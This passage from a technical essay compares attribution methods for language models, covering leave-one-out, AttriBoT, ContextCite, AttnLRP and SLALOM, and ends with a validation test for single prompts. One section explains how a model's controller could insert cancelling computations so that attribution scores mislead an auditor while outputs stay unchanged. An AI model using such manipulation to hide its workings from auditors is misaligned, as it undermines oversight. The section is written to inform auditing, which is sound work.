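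When larger Qwen models corrected a mistake, the scores of the instruction, the task and the earlier answer all became more negative. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. But correcting a mistake makes the target negative by definition, because the better token now has the higher logit. AttnLRP divides up the target, apart from what the softmax and biases absorb, so we would largely expect more negative scores whatever the reason for the improvement. How the decrease is distributed among the parts of the prompt is more informative.

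### Leave-one-out and its faster versions

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the leave-one-out score for a response $R$ to a question $Q$, with a context $C$ divided into sentences or paragraphs $s_i$:

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of the response from 0.9 to 0.3, the sentence scores $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. With the sentence deleted, the model computes the probability of the original response rather than writing a new one.

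Liu and colleagues combine three methods that together can make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. The software can reuse the keys and values of all the text before the deleted sentence, which made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast in practice. It can delete whole paragraphs first and then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. It can also use a smaller model from the same family to compute the probabilities. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several articles, the leave-one-out scores of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter one and 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter one.

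Gradients therefore have less of an advantage than a count of passes suggests. A run of the 1-billion-parameter model takes about a seventieth of the calculation of a run of the large one, so testing 50 sentences with the small model takes less calculation than a single run of the large model. (One could of course compute contribution scores with the small model too.)

The small model is a good substitute only if both models rely on the same text. Liu and colleagues found that their fast scores agreed more closely with passages people marked as important than with the large model's leave-one-out scores. So the models may agree mainly because the answer is in an obvious place. If the large model makes an unusual mistake, a small model may not share the reason for it.

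Liu and colleagues also tested a gradient method on three question-answering datasets with average lengths of 1,249 to 4,116 tokens. They measured how well each method found the sentences or paragraphs with exceptionally high leave-one-out scores in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Their own method balanced speed and accuracy better than the gradient method on all three datasets.

This comparison with AttriBoT tells us little about contribution scores, because the gradient method measured the size of the gradient over all tokens in a sentence or paragraph, without multiplying by the embeddings. That size also grows with the length of the passage. If all tokens have equally large gradients, a passage with four times as many tokens gets twice the score. The comparison also favours AttriBoT, because methods rank higher the more closely they match leave-one-out, which AttriBoT was built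 to approximate.

ContextCite, another of the methods they compared, deletes many sentences at once. It draws random selections of sentences to keep, runs the model on each shortened context, and fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i m_i$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the original response, and $m_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. Lasso, the fitting procedure, penalises large weights, so most sentences get a weight of zero. This suits questions whose answers depend on only a few sentences. In Liu and colleagues' tests, AttriBoT matched leave-one-out as closely as ContextCite did, with far less computation.

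### Why scores and removal can disagree

Redundant text is one reason. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the response gets a value of 1 if at least one is present and 0 if neither is. Now compare this with a question that requires two different facts, where the response gets a value of 1 only if both sentences are present. If ContextCite kept each sentence half the time and used no penalty, the scores for each of the two sentences would be:

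| Case | Leave-one-out | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Either sentence is enough | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both sentences are necessary | 1 | 0.5 |

Leave-one-out gives no credit to either of the redundant sentences, although together they determine the response. The linear fit gives them credit, but its weights are the same whether the second sentence repeats the first or completes it. Distinguishing the two cases requires deleting each sentence alone and then both together.

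Contribution scores can match either leave-one-out or the linear fit. In the earlier example, where a head divides its attention evenly between two identical values, each gets an ordinary score of 0.5, as in the linear fit, although suppressing either one changes nothing. For products, the ordinary score agrees with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP agrees with the linear fit. A disagreement with leave-one-out is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the scores are wrong.

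The method of removing text also affects the result. Deleting a sentence can leave a later "they" with nothing to refer to, and it shifts all the following text to earlier positions. Zeroing the embeddings keeps the positions but is also unnatural. For the SQuAD test, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* removed tokens only from the passage and left the rest of the prompt intact, because a broken sentence just before the answer could lower the answer's probability regardless of the content removed. The model's output may change because of such damage as well as the missing information, and a single measurement can't separate the two effects.

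Some of the disagreement can come from the two methods explaining different targets. Leave-one-out in *AttriBoT* explains the log-probability of the whole response, while a contribution score often explains a sum of logits. It makes sense to use the log-probability for both before comparing them.

### Limits in principle

A calculation based only on the gradient at the actual prompt can't guarantee a correct prediction of what deleting text will do, however well it does on benchmarks. The ordinary score depends only on how the model behaves very close to that prompt. If we changed how a model responds when one sentence is missing, without changing its behaviour near the full prompt, every ordinary score would stay the same, but that sentence's leave-one-out score could take any value.

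The objection is sound, but it concerns all conceivable models. Trained models have some regularity, so their behaviour near a prompt can still be informative about their behaviour further away. Only measurement can show how informative it is, and the results above are mostly poor for the ordinary score.

The modified score uses more than the gradient, but it also depends on how the model arranges its calculation. In the earlier test, a query of 2, a key of 3 and a value of 4 give an output of 24, and AttnLRP scores them 6, 6 and 12. If a model multiplied the key by the value first, then multiplied the result by the query, the output would still be 24, but the scores would be 12, 6 and 6. Both models compute the same function, so no removal test could tell them apart.

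Someone who controls a model could use this to make the scores misleading. If they added the first arrangement to the model and subtracted the second, the two would cancel exactly and no output would change, but the query's score would fall by 6 and the value's would rise by 6. Multiplying the added parts by 100 would change the scores by 600 instead.

The ordinary score is just as easy to manipulate in principle. For a token with embedding $e$ and a fixed vector $u$, one could add a small but steep wave to the target:

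$$0.001 \times \sin(10{,}000\; u \cdot e)$$

This changes the target by at most 0.001. But its slope can reach 10, so if $u \cdot e = 1$, it can change the token's score by up to 10.

Neither example shows how to alter a real language model, where the extra parts would have to fit into the existing layers. The examples matter mainly to an outside auditor who relies on scores from a model whose developer has something to hide, and less to someone debugging an unmodified open model. Removing text gives some protection against misleading scores, because the added parts hardly change the model's output for any prompt, shortened or not.

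Another objection is to adding scores together. *Attention Mechanisms Don’t Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers can't represent the linear or additive models that many attribution methods rely on, explicitly or implicitly. For example, if a text consists of one word repeated $n$ times and we ignore word order, a single attention head gives the same output for every $n$, because its attention weights always add up to one. An additive model's output would change by the same amount with every repetition. Leemann and colleagues propose a replacement called SLALOM, designed to match the structure of transformers, and report that it is either more accurate than competing approximations or equally accurate with much less computation.

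The result applies most directly to methods like ContextCite, whose linear model has to predict the output for many selections of text. Achtibat and colleagues also describe LRP and the ordinary score as additive, but in a weaker sense. These methods divide up the output for one prompt, which is always possible because any number can be written as a sum. Problems arise when someone uses the shares to predict the output with several parts of the prompt missing. Conservation doesn't help, because it only guarantees that the shares have the right total.

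Additive predictions sometimes work well. On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues compared the effect of deleting a whole paragraph with the sum of the effects of deleting each of its sentences, and found a correlation of 0.97. But most paragraphs in that dataset are irrelevant, and a relevant one may have only one sentence that matters. In both cases the two figures agree almost automatically. Facts that depend on each other are often in different paragraphs, so this comparison can't detect their combined effect.

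### A test for a single prompt

Because the best method varies between models, anyone who wants to draw conclusions from contribution scores should test them on the model and kind of prompt in question. A basic test takes only a few dozen runs:

1. Record the model's answer and its log-probability. Divide the context into sentences before looking at any scores, and leave the question itself out of the test.
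2. Add up the signed token scores in each sentence. Delete the highest-scoring sentence and compute the log-probability of the same answer again.
3. Do the same for 19 randomly chosen pieces of text of about the same length. If the scores were no better than chance, deleting the top-scoring sentence would cause the largest drop in only about one test out of 20.
4. Run the test again with ordinary scores and with a simple rule, such as picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question. If the modified score does no better than these, there is little reason to prefer it.
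5. Compute the scores again for a different target and compare the top sentences.

In the Everest example, suppose the log-probability of "320" falls from −0.1 to −3.0 when we delete the sentence with the height reached in 1922, and never falls below −0.5 when we delete other text of the same length. The answer then clearly depends on that sentence, as the scores said. (These figures are invented.)

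If deleting the sentence has no effect, the scores may be wrong. The passage may also state the height twice, in which case one should delete both statements together. Or the model may have learned the height in training. To test this, one can change 8,320 to 8,410 in the passage and see whether the model now writes "410". Editing a number also keeps the text natural, so it avoids the side effects of deletion.

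A single prompt can give a misleading result by chance. For a claim about a whole dataset, such as the one on gender-neutral translation, it is better to run the test on a random sample of outputs and report how often removing the top-scoring part caused a larger drop than removing randomly chosen parts.

For the second target, one can replace the log-probability with the difference between the logits of "320" and "595", or try several rival tokens. Tan and colleagues tried three additional pairs of tokens in each of 12 cases, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same, so some change is normal. But if a different sentence ranks first, the two targets probably measure different things, and it is best to report both results with their targets.
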